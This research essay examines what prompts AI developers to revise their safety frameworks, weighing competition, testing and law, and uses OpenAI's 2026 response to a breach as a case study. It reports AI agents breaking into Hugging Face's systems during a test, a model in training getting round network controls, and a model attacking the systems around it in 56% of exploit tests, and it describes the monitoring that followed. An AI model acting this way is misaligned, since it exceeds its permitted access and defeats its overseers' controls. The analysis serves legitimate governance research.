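| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 Sep 2025 | | OpenAI's GPT-5, Aug | | | |
| xAI, 30 Dec 2025 | | Google's Gemini 3, Nov | SB 53, 1 Jan | | |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | | OpenAI's first model rated High for cyber, Feb | | | |
| Meta 2, 7 Apr 2026 | | OpenAI's first model rated High for cyber, Feb | | | |
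| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | METR's review of its risk report, May | | EU fines for model developers due to start, 2 Aug | | |
| OpenAI rewrite announced, 18 Aug 2026 | Astra possibly Critical, 7 Aug | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, July | | Preparedness team reportedly disbanded, July (disputed) | Hugging Face breach, July |

A rival's launch came before ten of the eleven revisions, so competition at first looks like by far the best explanation. Six revisions followed a dated test or review, and three came before a deadline. The count for tests and reviews is probably too low. Anthropic's review of its first year, its inconclusive trial of biological risk and Meta's worrying early results from Muse Spark might also count, but their dates are not public.

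The events before the two revisions of spring 2025 support more than one explanation. In February, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Those results suggest planned learning. But NBC DFW covered Anthropic's version 2.1 as business news, noting that the company had just raised funding at a $61.5 billion valuation and that DeepSeek had made Chinese competition more evident. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's version 2 came shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety reviews short.

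In an update for the Paris summit dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "actively working on a revised version" of its framework, to publish later that year. The update came 67 days before version 2 and also predated the February test result, so that result can't have started the revision, though it may have affected the wording. DeepSeek's launch came 18 days before the update and could have started the revision, although OpenAI attributed the revision to a year of testing, expert feedback and research.

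A general weakness of the table is that it uses publication dates, and the decision to revise may be much older. Karnofsky had pushed for Anthropic's version 3.0 for a year, so the launches of that winter came too late to have given him the idea. A revision can also be prompted by an event that comes after it. Anthropic published version 2.2 eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and a developer has good reason to settle its rules before it launches a model.

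The length of the window is arbitrary too. Meta's revision came 96 days after California's SB 53 took effect, so a 90-day window would have missed the law even if the table had counted past deadlines. OpenAI (2026) expressly tied its Frontier Governance Framework to SB 53 and the EU Code, but published it on 28 May, 147 days after SB 53 took effect. The date alone would not have suggested the company's stated legal reason.

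### Why a coincidence proves little

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every 50 days. If these changes fell at random, a 90-day period would contain 1.8 of them on average (90 ÷ 50), and the chance that it contained none would be e^(−1.8), or about 0.17. The 90 days before any date would therefore contain at least one change of leader with a probability of about 0.83, even if no developer did anything on that date.

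Eleven revisions unrelated to competition would therefore produce about nine such coincidences. If the windows are treated as independent, ten or more would occur about 44% of the time, so the column that seemed to favour the competition view is roughly what chance would produce.

The figure of 0.83 is approximate. Some of the 17 changes will have been a developer's own launches, which put no pressure on that developer. If a third were, the chance of a rival taking the lead within 90 days falls to 0.70. It would fall further if launches came in bursts. But the table counts any notable launch by a rival, whether or not the model took the lead, and such launches are more frequent.

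Other kinds of event are also common. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a random 90-day period has at least a 50% chance of containing one. A yearly deadline falls within the next 90 days on about a quarter of all dates. If the three possible causes are independent, a random date has about a 94% chance of having at least one nearby (1 − 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.75), so anyone who looks for a trigger after the fact will nearly always find one.

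A shorter window would make the test stricter. The chance of a change of leader in any given week is only about 13%, so chance would be a poor explanation if five of ten revisions came within a week of one (a probability of about 0.5%). But a large rewrite like version 3.0 takes months, so this test is better suited to small edits and sudden reversals.

### What predicted revision at Stanford

A table of revisions also leaves out the periods when nobody revised anything. By July 2026, developers had had frameworks in place for well over 200 developer-months, and had revised them in fewer than twenty of those months. To show that rival launches lead to revisions, one would have to show that revisions are more common after a launch than at other times.

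In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou reconstructed the history of Stanford University's written rules from archives going back to its opening in 1891. They recorded when the university created, revised or abolished each rule, and used event history analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers also use to study survival. The method estimates how likely a rule is to change in the next short period, given that it has not changed yet, and how that likelihood varies with conditions such as government action or the rule's age. Years without changes also count as evidence, because they show the conditions under which rules stayed the same.

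The most relevant result is in Zhou's 1993 article from the same research. External crises and shocks helped explain when Stanford created new rules, but revisions of existing rules depended more on internal learning and on what was on decision-makers' agenda. Schulz found that new rules became rarer as the stock of rules grew, apparently because existing rules absorbed problems that would otherwise have needed new ones. The book also treats rules as connected, so that changing one can bring related ones up for revision.

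At Stanford, then, revising a rule without a crisis was ordinary. Zhou's distinction also fits safety frameworks, since outside pressure explains when developers first published them much better than when they revised them. The Stanford result gives some support to planned learning, and some to the garbage can view, since an agenda determines which problems get attention.

The comparison with Stanford is limited. Stanford was not trying to prevent catastrophes, and keeping a rule on examinations would not have let a rival overtake it in a few months. The researchers also had nearly a century of records. With only nineteen revisions of safety frameworks, eight of them at one company, the same method could hardly separate the effects of launches, tests, laws and staff changes.

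### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 is an example of a response to a failure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced stricter safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

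Even for this announcement, dates alone would not identify the cause, because its row has an entry in every column but one. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Politics is another possible cause, because lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

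Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused the research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

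The text of the framework has changed much more slowly. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI used the existing framework to conclude that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. This was the company's first decision at the Critical level.

OpenAI has since published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, which gives early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a training run and says the company is working on a framework to codify them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections from research through to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on that post, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round network controls on 20 September. On 1 December, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes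 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported a proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds.

None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The company had apparently not published one by the start of December, 15 weeks after the announcement. A count of revised frameworks would therefore show no response to the best-known failure of the year.

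OpenAI's stated reason is close to planned learning. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored their urgency (Fortune, 2026). In its own post, it lists the breach first of two developments that added urgency to the work. Both statements could be true, since the framework already required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, whether or not a breach had occurred. But companies usually prefer to be seen as planning ahead rather than reacting. If OpenAI plays down a public failure, a developer's claim to have revised its rules proactively deserves some caution, because there may have been a failure it didn't disclose.

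The content of the measures is better evidence of what caused them. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its most important training runs. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach explains why the rule starts at Sol. The Astra test result does not, because OpenAI had rated Sol as High rather than Critical. But the test result better explains OpenAI's decision on 7 August to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

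Most of this fits Cyert and March's account, in which organisations look for solutions close to the symptom of a problem. The remedies include stronger isolation for code that a model writes, and network controls designed so that one compromised system does not open a route to the internet. They are also specific and expensive. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

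OpenAI also used the failure to design a test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never did. A later revision based on this test would look like the result of planned learning, though OpenAI created the test only because of an accident.

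Every measure in OpenAI's August post tightens something, whereas Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them. It is too early to conclude from one case that organisations tighten rules after a failure and otherwise loosen them. The post is also OpenAI's own description of its response, and developers tend to leave out of such documents what they have loosened. The new framework will allow a fairer comparison once someone can check it against version 2.

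### What drafts, minutes and rejected options would show

Political scientists use process tracing to find causes within a single case. They follow the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome, and ask what evidence they would expect at each step under each explanation. Stephen Van Evera's guide to research methods (1997) distinguishes a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, from a "smoking gun", which is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true.

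A rival's launch in the 90 days before a revision is only a hoop test for the competition view: the view must pass it, but passing adds little support. If such a launch always preceded revisions caused by competition, and chance produces one 83% of the time, finding one multiplies the odds in favour of competition by only 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.83). A memo recommending that the company drop a rule because a rival has overtaken it could be much stronger evidence. If such a memo would turn up in 40% of cases where competition was the cause and 2% of the others, finding one multiplies the odds by 20. It would take about 17 revisions in a row, each preceded by a rival's launch, to provide evidence that strong.

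Internal records could also contain strong evidence for the other views. A first draft that cited a test result and corrected the fault it exposed would support planned learning. If a company's lawyers had matched the new text to a statute line by line, the law would be the obvious cause. Minutes showing that an older clause was added only because its author happened to be at the meeting would support the garbage can view.

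Records of rejected options may be the most useful, because a published framework contains only the proposal that was adopted. Suppose a developer drops its rule that outside experts must test every model for a month before release. The experts have found nothing new in two years, and a rival has just launched a better model, so either planned learning or competition could explain the timing. The company's files show that a manager had proposed letting the experts test the model while the company prepared the launch, which was expected to cause no delay. If the company rejected this because the tests were uninformative, it was acting on what it had learned. If it accepted the proposal but dropped it after finding that the tests would still add a week, competition is the better explanation.

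Such records can mislead, because people who expect a lawsuit or an investigation write careful minutes, and members of the same committee may support a change for different reasons. A missing memo is also weak evidence that competition wasn't the cause. In the example above, finding no memo multiplies the odds of competition by about 0.6, since 60% of revisions caused by competition would leave no memo.

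Limited access is the greater obstacle to learning why a policy was revised. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Their task is also to study models and safeguards, not the reasons for policy revisions.

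Government revisions are easier to follow step by step, because governments publish many of their bills, amendments and votes. Researchers can therefore start with laws when tracing revisions.
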